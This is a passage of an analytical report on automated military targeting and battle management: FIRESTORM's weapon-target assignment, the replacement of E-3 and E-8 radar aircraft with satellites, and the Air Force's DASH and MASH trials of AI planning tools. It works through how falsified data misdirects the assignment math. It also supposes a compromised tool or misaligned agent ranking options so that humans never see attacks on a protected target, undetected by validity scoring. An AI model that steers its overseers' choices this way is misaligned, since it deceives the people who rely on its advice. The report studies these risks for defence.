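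Speed also limits what the person in the loop can do. If the whole sequence takes 20 seconds, the operator has less than 20 seconds to assess the situation and decide. An operator who doubts a recommendation can stop to investigate, but then the engagement takes minutes again.

### The misfires

*Lessons learned*, Roque's report for Janes, a defense intelligence company, covers the demonstration that the secretary of the Army and the Army's chief of staff attended on September 23. The Army seemed to reach its 20-second goal, but there were multiple misfires. Tension rose in the command post, and people began to ask whether the network was the single point of failure.

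Lacdan's article for the Army also acknowledges that the demonstrations did not hit all their targets. Neither account counts the failed shots or establishes why they failed, so the misfires could have come from the weapons, the network or the software. Murray and Hagner don't mention the misfires, but report that FIRESTORM rose from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness, roughly from a laboratory experiment to a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

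General Joseph Martin, the Army's vice chief of staff, liked what he saw but told reporters that the technology was not mature enough to start a formal program. Coffman admitted that the network the Army had built for the event would not be enough for a larger force.

If the network caused the misfires, the failure was fairly safe, because a weapon that doesn't receive an order doesn't fire. The accounts of Yuma don't describe any test with a false order.

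The Army could also change FIRESTORM very quickly without a company's permission, because the government owned the program. Coffman told The Washington Times (2020) that coders had altered it in real time at the edge of the battlefield, and Murray and Hagner describe the teams at Yuma revising code every night. In a war, such quick changes would carry the same risk as the contractors' patches in the ABMS exercise, so the Army would need a way to review them almost as fast as the coders made them.

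### The weapon-target assignment problem

The Army doesn't appear to have published FIRESTORM's algorithm. Ketula Patel, the program's manager, told AFCEA that the system used a decision tree, which reaches a recommendation by working through a series of factors. In 2020 the tree had only one "decision node," and her team planned to add many more for 2021.

Mathematicians have studied the underlying problem for decades. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, give a standard version of it, here without their extra term for the cost of each weapon. Let $V_j$ be the value of target $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that shooter $i$ destroys it. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if shooter $i$ fires at target $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The program must choose these variables to solve

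$$\min_x \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

with each shooter used at most once:

$$\sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The product is the chance that target $j$ survives every shot at it, assuming the shots succeed or fail independently. Multiplying this chance by the target's value and summing over all targets gives the total value the enemy can expect to have left.

Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 6. Shooter A destroys target 1 with probability 0.8 and target 2 with probability 0.7. Shooter B's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. If A fires at target 1 and B at target 2, the expected value left is 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. If they switch targets, it is 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. The second plan is better because B is weak against target 2, while A is good against both.

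Now suppose an intruder changes B's probability against target 1 from 0.6 to 0.3. The program has no way of knowing that the number is false, so it calculates the results in the right-hand column:

| Plan | Value left with the true numbers | Value left according to the altered data |
|---|---|---|
| A on target 1, B on target 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| A on target 2, B on target 1 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Both on target 1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
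| Both on target 2 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

The program now recommends the first plan. Changing one number has redirected both shooters, including A, whose numbers are all correct. The intruder didn't have to forge an order, because the commander would approve the plan and the software would send it as usual. Any false number below 0.5 would have had the same effect.

A commander would probably not notice the mistake, because the new plan sends the better shooter against the more valuable target, which looks at least as sensible as the best plan. To catch it, somebody would have to know that B's probability should be 0.6.

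The damage here is modest, since the enemy keeps 6.8 instead of 5.8 out of a total of 16. But an intruder could change the value of a target. Raising the first target's value from 10 to 14 would send both shooters against it and leave the second untouched, which would suit an enemy who wanted to protect the second. The formula also has no term for whether a target is friendly. If someone put a friendly unit on the list with a high enough value, the program would assign a weapon to it, and only the people who reviewed the target or received the order could prevent the attack.

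FIRESTORM's reaction to false data might have depended on its algorithm. Finding the best plan is easy with two shooters, but 20 shooters and 20 targets allow about 3 × 10²⁶ plans if each shooter can also hold fire. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Programs therefore often use shortcuts, and a common one is to make one assignment at a time, always choosing the one that destroys the most value.

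In the example above, this shortcut starts by sending A against target 1, because that removes 8 points. B can then remove only 1.2 points, whichever target it fires at, and the result is 6.8. The shortcut misses the best plan even with accurate data, so lowering B's number to 0.3 would not help the intruder. No one can work out which false numbers would have mattered most without knowing FIRESTORM's algorithm.

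The 2020 demonstrations provided evidence that FIRESTORM could choose weapons quickly, but not that it chose well. Patel considered finding the best weapon as important as saving time, but she said in 2021 that her team had no data to measure how good FIRESTORM's choices were. The team planned to run simulations in fiscal year 2022 and score them.

Mammadov and colleagues want to do without a central program, which they regard as a single point of failure and a communications bottleneck. In their method, each unit calculates bids for its own weapons, and the units compare bids until they agree. An intruder in one unit could falsify only that unit's bids. But all the units still rely on the same list of targets and values, so a false entry there could misdirect many of them.

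### The other services and the allies join

The second Project Convergence, in October and November 2021, was much larger. According to C4ISRNET's *At second Project Convergence, US Army experiments with joint operations* (2021), the Army tested about 110 technologies and 27 combinations of sensors and shooters, up from six the year before. The 15 types of sensor and 19 types of shooter could form 285 pairs, so the Army had tried fewer than a tenth of the connections that a combat cloud would need to offer.

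Before the event, Patel's team was working to connect FIRESTORM to about 20 other systems, including the Air Force's ABMS. AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) adds that soldiers would use the program for the first time. Patel expected it to serve everyone from the commander of a single tank to a joint task force, which directs forces from several services. A tank commander who saw a target could still shoot without consulting FIRESTORM. When there were too many targets, the program would help by calling on weapons outside the tank's own unit.

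The hardest part was building a shared picture of the battlefield. Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army ‘struggling’ to see joint battlefield* (2021) reports that a commander who wanted to see all the services' forces would have needed four screens. Murray blamed procedures and policies more than technology, but he also cited incompatible data and message formats. In a missile defense scenario, data from the services' sensors arrived too late to give commanders an accurate location for the threat.

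These problems limited FIRESTORM's usefulness to a joint commander, but the four separate pictures also made it possible to cross-check a suspicious target. A single screen would remove that check unless its software showed where the services' reports disagreed.

Colonel André Abadie, one of the planners, told reporters that the network didn't work but that people had made significant progress on it. The Army tried to simulate an enemy disrupting its communications or faking its navigation signals. C4ISRNET doesn't describe anyone altering the data that FIRESTORM used. Outsiders had less chance to judge the results because the Army gave no live demonstration on its 2021 media day.

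British and Australian forces joined in 2022, when the Army held the experiment at two bases in California. Breaking Defense's *How Project Convergence is informing British, Australian military modernization* (2022) reports that an Australian drone swarm sent target data to FIRESTORM. American sensors also sent targeting data to Australia electronically for the first time, with people in the loop, and Australian forces then carried out a live-fire mission there.

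*Project Convergence 2022* (Lacdan, 2022) describes what seems to be the same experiment. American sensors detected an adversary, and FIRESTORM passed the information to the Australians, who could then decide whether to attack. FIRESTORM had some control over the Australians' picture of the battlefield but could not task their weapons.

A false order from an American hub would therefore have had no authority in Australia, but a false target could still have misled the Australians unless they had another source to check it against.

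### What became of FIRESTORM

In 2021 FIRESTORM was still a research project, not a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a program with formal approval and its own place in the budget. In January 2023 the Army still seemed to be planning to field it. *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) reports that FIRESTORM would pair sensors with weapons for brigades and smaller units. Other software would do this for higher headquarters, so FIRESTORM's expected role was narrower than the one Patel had described in 2021.

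FIRESTORM may have ended as a separate product after that. *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* (Arnold, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes current software from the laboratory that developed FIRESTORM but doesn't mention FIRESTORM itself. It does discuss the Artillery Execution Suite, which Breaking Defense (2025) identifies as the targeting software in Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's later command system. The omission is only weak evidence that the Army canceled FIRESTORM, since the article doesn't claim to list everything the laboratory makes, and engineers may have reused parts of the program under another name.

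## Replacing the aircraft with satellites and ground networks, 2018 to 2026

While the Army and the Air Force tested software that matched sensors to weapons, the Air Force was giving up the aircraft whose crews already did much of that work. In 2018 it decided not to buy a successor to the E-8 JSTARS, which tracked vehicles on the ground. By 2025 the Pentagon also wanted to cancel the successor to the E-3 AWACS, which tracks aircraft. Satellites would take over the sensing, and people in ground centers would make the decisions. The Pentagon reversed itself on the E-3's successor in the spring of 2026, after an Iranian strike hit one of the last 16 E-3s.

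### JSTARS goes first

When the Air Force retired its last E-8 in November 2023, it had been working on a replacement network for five years. Lieutenant Colonel Todd Myers, who ran the ABMS programs, acknowledged in an interview with the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, that the early exercises delivered nothing the service could maintain for years. After taking over the program, the Rapid Capabilities Office spent a couple of years writing the requirements, cost estimates and maintenance plans.

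In 2021 the Mitchell Institute argued that the Air Force should keep each old system until its replacement had passed the most demanding tests. The Air Force instead retired the E-8 JSTARS before its replacement had passed such tests. It had a reason, because it doubted the E-8 would survive against strong enemies, and an aircraft that would be shot down early is a poor fallback. But the Mitchell Institute also pointed out that many operations are against weaker enemies, and the E-8 could have kept working in those.

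### The E-3 fleet and the strike of March 2026

The E-3 fleet shrank more slowly. Defense Daily's *No More AWACS Retirements Until USAF Submits AMTI Plan, Senate Says* reports that the Air Force had retired 15 since 2023. That left 16, and Boeing delivered the newest of them in 1992. According to Military Times' *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026), the fleet's mission-capable rate in fiscal year 2024 was 55.68 percent. At that rate, about nine of the 16 would be able to fly a mission on an average day.

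The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Nearly 40 percent of the E-3 fleet, or about six aircraft, went to the Middle East. On March 27, Iran fired missiles and drones at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and hit one of the E-3s. Army Recognition's *US suffers first ever combat loss of E-3 Sentry early warning aircraft* (2026) reports that the aircraft was parked on a crowded apron with refueling tankers.

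The E-3 was almost certainly destroyed, though some official language is more cautious. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites one report that the aircraft was damaged and a later one that it took "a direct hit." But *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike* (Rogoway, 2026) includes pictures of the wreck, and in June a House committee voted to lower the minimum fleet size from 16 to 15.

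The strike is weak evidence about whether a radar aircraft can survive near modern air defenses, because Iran hit this one on the ground. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war, more than half of them MQ-9 drones. None is an E-3 hit in flight, but that may only be because E-3 crews stayed far from air defenses. The loss is better evidence of how much a small fleet depends on its bases, because a single attack removed about a sixth of the E-3s in the region.

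Ground sensors fared no better than aircraft. In the first days of the war Iran struck the radar of an American missile defense battery in Jordan, which the battery needs to search for or track targets by itself, according to Military Times. Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) carries an Associated Press investigation that used satellite images to document more than 115 Iranian strikes on 26 sites. The United States moved aircraft and other equipment out of the Persian Gulf. Replacing a radar aircraft with a radar at a known location would therefore have solved little.

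### The dispute over the E-7

The Air Force had planned to buy up to 26 E-7 Wedgetails, Boeing 737s with a fixed radar on their backs, to replace the E-3. Australia, South Korea and Turkey already fly versions of the E-7. 45eNord.ca's *Dans une tournure ironique des événements, la Maison Blanche veut attaquer* (2026) reports that the date for the first usable American aircraft had slipped from 2027 to 2032. The price per aircraft had risen from $588 million to $724 million.

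In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Pentagon proposed canceling the E-7. It would instead buy more E-2D Hawkeyes, much smaller Navy radar aircraft that fly from carriers, and wait for satellites. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Congress that most surveillance would eventually come from space, and Pentagon leaders said the E-7 could not survive in modern combat.

Retired Air Force leaders campaigned against the cancellation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA*, they argued that the satellite technology was not ready. Congress sided with them, providing $1.1 billion for E-7 prototypes, prohibiting the Pentagon from ending the program, and barring the Air Force from retiring any more E-3s that year.

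The Pentagon complied with little enthusiasm. FlightGlobal's *US E-7 Wedgetail prototypes advance despite Pentagon opposition* (2026) quotes Air Force Secretary Troy Meink four days before the war as saying that Congress had told the service to deliver a plan for the next stage, but "Deliver a plan does not mean we're going to put it in the budget." By then seven NATO countries had dropped their plan to buy E-7s, citing Washington's apparent lack of confidence in the aircraft.

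The war changed the Pentagon's position. In May Hegseth told House appropriators that he had asked for E-7 money after all, as Camargos Pereira (2026) reports in *Pentagon confirms it will continue with the acquisition of E-7 Wedgetails*. On June 17 the White House budget office requested about $1.55 billion for the E-7, with $651 million of it to be taken from the Navy's Hawkeye purchases. Military Times' *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved the E-7 money but restored the Hawkeye funding. The committee wrote that the war had reinforced the need for "a credible airborne battle management capability."

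The Air Force does not yet have an E-7 fleet. It has seven of the aircraft on contract, all for development, and the committee wants to know how many it intends to buy and when. *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in August the service was still looking for companies that could build crew training devices.

The E-7 prototype program also uses the Pentagon's fast prototyping and fielding route. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. The E-7 may be less risky than most of these programs, since other air forces already fly it, but the American version is a new design.

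### Tracking from orbit

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. It detects movement from the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency when a target moves toward the radar or away from it:

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

Here $v$ is the target's speed toward the radar and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. If the wavelength is 3 centimeters, a truck approaching at 15 meters per second shifts the echo by 1,000 hertz.

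A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7,600 meters per second, so the ground is also moving relative to its radar. When the radar looks to the side, stationary ground only a tenth of a degree farther forward than a moving truck produces the same Doppler shift as the truck. For a radar aircraft flying at 200 meters per second, the angle is about four degrees, which makes the truck much easier to separate from its surroundings.

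One remedy is to carry two antennas, one behind the other. If they are four meters apart, the rear antenna reaches the front one's old position half a millisecond later and repeats the measurement. Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the echo from the ground, which hasn't moved. The truck's echo doesn't cancel, because the truck has come about 8 millimeters closer in that time, shortening the echo's round trip by about half a wavelength.

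Aircraft move faster, so they stand out more clearly unless they fly across the radar's line of sight. But they are harder to track, because an airliner covers about 150 kilometers in ten minutes, and a satellite network that observed it only every ten minutes might confuse it with another aircraft.

Distance is another problem for satellites, because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. An echo from 1,000 kilometers away is about 120 times weaker than one from 300 kilometers. But a satellite has a much wider view. Its line of sight to the ground reaches about 2,400 kilometers from an altitude of 500 kilometers, compared with about 340 kilometers for an aircraft at 9 kilometers.

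The satellite keeps moving, however, so if its radar works within 1,000 kilometers of the point directly below, it can see any one place for less than five minutes at a time. Watching the whole Earth continuously would take about 160 such satellites even if their coverage areas never overlapped, and more in practice.

### Satellite contracts and dates

On May 29, 2026, the U.S. Space Force awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft. Military Times' *SpaceX awarded $4 billion Space Force contract to track airborne threats* (2026) reports that the Space Force expects a constellation by 2028 and second and third generations by 2035. Officials had previously talked about having the first working system in the 2030s. The Space Force requested $7.06 billion for the program in fiscal year 2027.

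Coverage will probably begin with particular regions. The award announcement doesn't seem to have included the number of satellites, but Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026) reports an order for 18 launches of sensing and targeting satellites. If all 18 carried aircraft-tracking satellites, each would need to carry nine to reach a total of 160.

Very little is public about what has already flown. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, reports in *SpaceX giúp Mỹ giám sát mọi máy bay từ không gian* that the United States had been testing prototype aircraft-tracking sensors in orbit for at least a year, in great secrecy. It also reports that satellites are being developed to track vehicles, the job JSTARS once did. The article appears to retell other reports, so it is weak evidence, and a successful prototype would not show that a full constellation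 could track aircraft in a crowded sky.

The Space Force presents the satellites as a complement to aircraft. Dossett (2026) also writes in *SpaceX wins $4 billion Space Force contract for satellites* that they won't replace the current aircraft. But 45eNord.ca reports that the long-term goal is to move most aircraft tracking into space, which would leave little for the current aircraft's radar to do.

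### The people on the ground

A satellite can locate an aircraft, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. The Air Force is building two main systems for this decision.

Cloud-based command and control is software for the air defense sectors, the regional centers that guard American airspace. Myers said battle managers often had to watch several screens and work out by hand which reports belonged to the same aircraft. The new software combines the data, helps battle managers spot unusual tracks and shows where friendly forces are. He also wanted it to suggest courses of action, but his priority was the storage, computing power and data standards that AI would need.

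The Tactical Operations Center-Light is a smaller kit that battle managers can take with them. According to Brown, they used it with AI to direct attacks at longer range during an Army-run experiment in California in the spring of 2025. A kit like this is harder to find and bomb than a fixed center. In 1962, MITRE had wanted to put BUIC's computers in vans for the same reason.

Air battle managers work in ground centers and on the E-3, and the same Air Force squadron trains people for both. They hold whatever tasking and release authority their commander has delegated. Moving from an aircraft to a tent changes where their information comes from but not their authority.

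An E-3 crew has a radar on its aircraft and can talk directly to any fighter within radio range. A ground crew far from the battle needs satellites or distant radars to see it, computers to process what they detect, and relays to reach the pilots. Airforce Technology's *US Space Force awards $4.16bn space-based sensing deal to SpaceX* (2026) describes the aircraft-tracking program as a combination of sensors in space, secure communications and processing on the ground. If any of these fails, the battle manager may lose its view of the battle.

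Software can also fail without an enemy attack. The Mitchell Institute describes a planning system from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq whose fuel calculations were so bad that the staff in Qatar who scheduled tankers did them by hand and typed in the answers. They could do this because they knew the work well enough to recognize a bad plan, a skill that people may lose if they only approve the software's suggestions.

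### Golden Dome

Dossett cites a Reuters report that the new satellites are expected to help track missiles for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defense system. Golden Dome's command software would have to combine tracks from many sensors, choose an interceptor for each missile and pass on permission to fire. SAGE did much the same against bombers, but its operators had far more time to respond.

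The executive order that began the project in January 2025 called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles while their engines were still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. In that time, satellites must detect the launch, software must calculate where the missile will be, and the interceptor must get there, which might leave a person well under a minute to decide whether to fire.

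The designers could require that person's approval for every shot and accept that some missiles will get past. Or a commander could approve the conditions in advance, much as planners set the criteria for sending fighters, and let the software fire whenever the conditions are met. The commander would keep the legal authority in both designs, but in the second the software would in practice decide when to fire, and anyone who altered it could waste the interceptors on missiles that didn't exist or hold them back from real ones.

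Advance approval would also remove the kind of human check that caught the moon echoes in 1960. Requiring a click for every shot would add little protection by itself, because the operator would have no time to investigate, as with FIRESTORM. Requiring independent sensors to agree before the system can fire would probably add more, provided the sensors don't depend on the same software.

### What a separate crew could catch

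Suppose an intruder alters the software that processes satellite data so that an airliner appears to be a bomber. An E-3 crew nearby would have its own radar track and might notice that the aircraft's height, speed or transponder signal didn't fit a bomber. A battle manager on the ground might have a second radar's report, unless the software had already merged it into a single track.

The new arrangement could keep this check if it showed the separate reports and processed them with different programs. The Space Force's choice of suppliers may help, since Aviation Week's *Three Additional Space-Based AMTI Vendors Revealed* (2026) counts 12 companies in the program, and their sensors are unlikely to share every flaw. But SpaceX also holds a $2.29 billion contract for a satellite network to carry military data, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027. SpaceX would then supply some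 of the sensors and some of the links, and an intruder in its systems might be able to affect both.

An E-3 crew could also question a strange order from headquarters while continuing to warn and direct fighters using its own radar. A ground crew could question the order just as easily, but if it stopped trusting the network, it could not keep warning and directing fighters unless it had a local radar and a way to reach the pilots.

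The aircraft crews were never a reliable safeguard, as the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown showed. On March 2, 2026, friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es over Kuwait, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the United States had sent several E-3s to the region. The Service's account doesn't establish whether an E-3 was watching that airspace or what caused the mistake. Better software might have prevented the mistake by showing every battery where the friendly aircraft were.

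The strongest arrangement would probably use satellites for their reach and keep some aircraft with their own radars and crews. Congress is pushing the Air Force toward that mix, though mainly because it fears a gap in coverage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Vote to Keep Hold on E-3 Retirements* describes a House committee's proposal to make the Air Force certify that replacing the E-3 with the E-7 won't reduce its warning, battle management or command abilities. The Air Force could meet that condition even if E-7 crews relied on the same merged tracks as everyone else.

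## AI proposes the battle plan: the Air Force trials of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of trials in Las Vegas in which companies wrote AI tools for air battle managers and tested them in simulated fights. The Air Force calls each trial a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). By September the tools were proposing whole courses of action, and in May 2026 a larger trial called MASH ran tools from several companies one after another. The tools could only make recommendations, and people decided what to do with them. But some tools made so many proposals that nobody could have read more than a small share.

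### Battle management as 13 decisions

SAGE's engineers automated the parts of the job they could define exactly, such as a fighter's heading, and left the rest to people. The Air Force team behind the new trials wanted to define the rest too. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed the team's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each subfunction consists of one decision and the information someone needs to make it.

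In the trials, software performed three of the 13. For a disabled Navy ship drifting toward an enemy coast, "perceive actionable entity" means working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, such as protecting the ship or rescuing its crew. "Match effectors" means ranking the aircraft, ships and weapons that could carry out those actions, which is close to what FIRESTORM did for the Army. "Generate battle courses of action" means adding the timing and the support they would need, such as tankers and jamming.

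Zall told Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, that the model helps engineers separate tasks that suit machines from those that need people. He disliked hearing battle management called an art, because that ended conversations in which science had something to offer. He had a point, since engineers can't test software for an undefined job. But the definition may be wrong. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reports that officials worried companies had built earlier demonstrations on flawed or outdated models, which could lead troops to make bad decisions faster.

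The model might also help planners spread the work among several sites. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024) sought companies' views on this. If different sites handled different decisions, an intruder in one site might control only part of the process.

### The first two trials

In DASH 1, software worked out which actions were possible. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that four companies and a team of Air Force coders built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then fought similar but not identical ones with the new tools.

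Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team running the trial, said that average decision time fell to one-seventh of what it had been. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the run with the tools always came second, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

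In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to matching weapons with targets. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event for the article *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When the AI tool received an order to deal with a target, it produced a ranked list of ways to do it, often with reasons. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyberattacks.

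Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times as fast per plan.

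Ohlund's figure of 16 minutes may include the time a person spent reading the list and choosing from it. Without that time, it would be about one minute. The Air Force hasn't explained the difference. If the figure does include that time, it is the more useful one, because someone has to read a plan before a commander can act on it.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

The best-known result comes from DASH 3, in September 2025, when the tools had to produce full courses of action. Seven teams again built the tools, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media distribution service, reports that the software could produce a plan in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid." People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

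These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best tool with people's typical performance. The service's public accounts don't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans, the criteria or the judges' names. They also don't make clear whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Henley's description of DASH 1 is the fullest account of the method, but it covers how the runs were set up and leaves out the grading.

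Picking the best of seven tools makes the result look better than it should. Suppose all seven were equally good, with 85 percent of their plans valid, and the judges graded 30 plans from each. The top tool would then score about 93 percent on average through luck alone. But luck can't explain the gap between 97 and 48.

The trial's conditions explain more of the result. Ohlund described them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the battle managers' normal training, gave them an hour and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial was unclassified, so participants could not use the real performance data they knew from work.

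People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of instructions and spreadsheets that included each weapon's chance of success. Unlike the best tools, the people often forgot or misremembered it. But the company whose tool scored 97 percent had first standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions for it. The time of under a minute presumably excludes that work, which somebody would have to repeat whenever the data changed in a war.

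War involves unfamiliar problems, pressure and more information than anyone can remember, so it was reasonable for DASH 3 to test those conditions. But the trial is much weaker evidence that software would beat an experienced crew at the work the crew trains for. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps.

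### Plans that looked sound

Some of the plans in DASH 2 would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described one kind of mistake, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, even though cloud can hide a target's heat. Such a plan might still have an aircraft in range and a warhead big enough for the target, so an officer who checked only those things would approve it.

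Claude described the errors as subtle and blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks. The Air Force Test Center's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both accounts can be true, because people in these trials made mistakes when they forgot things, while the software made them because its programmers had left something out. An officer who has spent years catching colleagues' mistakes may therefore have little practice at catching the software's.

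A single software flaw can also cause many bad recommendations. Ohlund said that one fix to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90, which means the flaw spoiled at least a fifth of the tool's output. In a tool that made 6,000 proposals an hour, that would be about 1,200 bad ones. Because these errors share a cause, they are easier to fix once somebody has found it, but until then a battle manager who rejects one bad option may pick another with the same problem.

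DASH 3 didn't show whether the developers had fixed the trouble with weather, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund also reported that his team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up. But a check for hallucinations could miss a plan that ignores the clouds, because such a plan contains no made-up facts.

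An ordinary program could catch some of these errors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Ryan Tseng, the president of the defense company Shield AI, proposes keeping language models in a separate part of an aircraft's system from flight controls and other critical functions that don't need their creativity. A battle management system could similarly let an AI tool propose a plan and have a separate, fixed program check its fuel, range and weather. The fixed program would catch only the mistakes its designers had anticipated, but they would now know to check for cloud cover.

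### What a person can do with 6,000 options

Six thousand options for 20 problems is 300 per problem. A battle manager who examined all of them in the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each option. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one person can examine 120 options in an hour, or six of the 300 for each problem. Ten people who divided the list without overlap could examine 60 per problem, or a fifth of the total.

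The tools ranked their proposals, so a battle manager would naturally start at the top. That is a sensible way to use a long list, but the software's ranking then determines which six options the person chooses from. Those six may not be very different, because a program can easily reach 300 proposals by varying the aircraft or timing in a few basic ideas.

An intruder who wanted to protect an enemy command post could have the software rank every option that attacks it below tenth place, without inserting any bad plans. The options at the top would all still be valid. A test like the one in DASH 3 could still give the tool 97 percent, because it measures whether the plans would work, not whether the software ranked a better one too low. A misaligned agent could do the same. Battle managers could guard against this by looking at a few options further down the list, or by having another company's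 tool rank the same options.

Accepting the top option without checking it would be risky even if the tool isn't deceptive. If 97 percent of top-ranked plans are valid, the chance that at least one of 20 is flawed is about 46 percent. If only 70 percent are valid, an average of six in 20 would be flawed. Research on how readily people defer to machines suggests that some battle managers under pressure would accept the top option unchecked.

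The Air Force expects the software's part to grow. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that a human in the loop helps work out the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts, prioritizes and sequences them, and the person makes "some final decisions." Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the trials, said that a human would always be the final decision-maker. That promise matters because a person can refuse all six options, but it gives the person much less control over what those options are.

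### MASH and the orchestrator

Each of the 2025 trials tested one decision. In May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) combined all three decisions. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that every simulation used three tools from different teams. The first tool proposed actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons and other capabilities that could carry them out, and the third built courses of action around those capabilities.

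Companies don't all store or label data in the same way, so the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program called an orchestrator to pass information between the tools. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, adds that the laboratory gave all the tools a common interface, so a battle manager saw the same kind of screen whichever company's software was running.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking the week before, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results showed a big gain in speed but the analysis was still under way. Neither account includes the share of plans that were valid.

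That figure would be useful because errors can build up along a chain of tools. If each tool is right 97 percent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of three is right about 91 percent of the time and a chain of 13 only 67 percent. People can catch some mistakes between steps, but every check uses some of the time the software saved. The tools can also interact badly, as the National Academies committee warned about ABMS, so improving one tool might make the plans worse.

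The Air Force used the orchestrator again in the latest DASH, which it announced on September 8, 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A Space Force member led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes a laboratory manager who said government ownership of the orchestrator freed the service from "a single vendor's closed architecture." Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth said the team had built the framework so that tools that passed could move to the classified networks airmen would use in a war.

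Government ownership has security advantages too. If the Air Force suspects one company's tool, it can replace it with a competitor's. It can also give the same problem to two tools and investigate when they disagree. A compromised tool would then affect only one step, and only until someone noticed.

The orchestrator itself is harder to replace. All the tools exchange data through it, so an intruder who controlled it could possibly change a tool's ranking, or feed the same false data to competing tools so that they agreed. The common screen could make this harder to notice, because a battle manager used to one company's software can't tell from the layout that something else has replaced it. Each tool could sign its output digitally, and the screen could check the signature and show which tool made each proposal. The Air Force's accounts of these trials don't describe any attempt to tamper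 with the orchestrator or its data.

### Options that a battle manager may not execute

The software can propose actions that its user isn't authorized to order. Ohlund said an air battle manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect" but should prepare those options for the general, as a good staff officer would. He wants computers to go through every possible combination and present the best options to the right commander.

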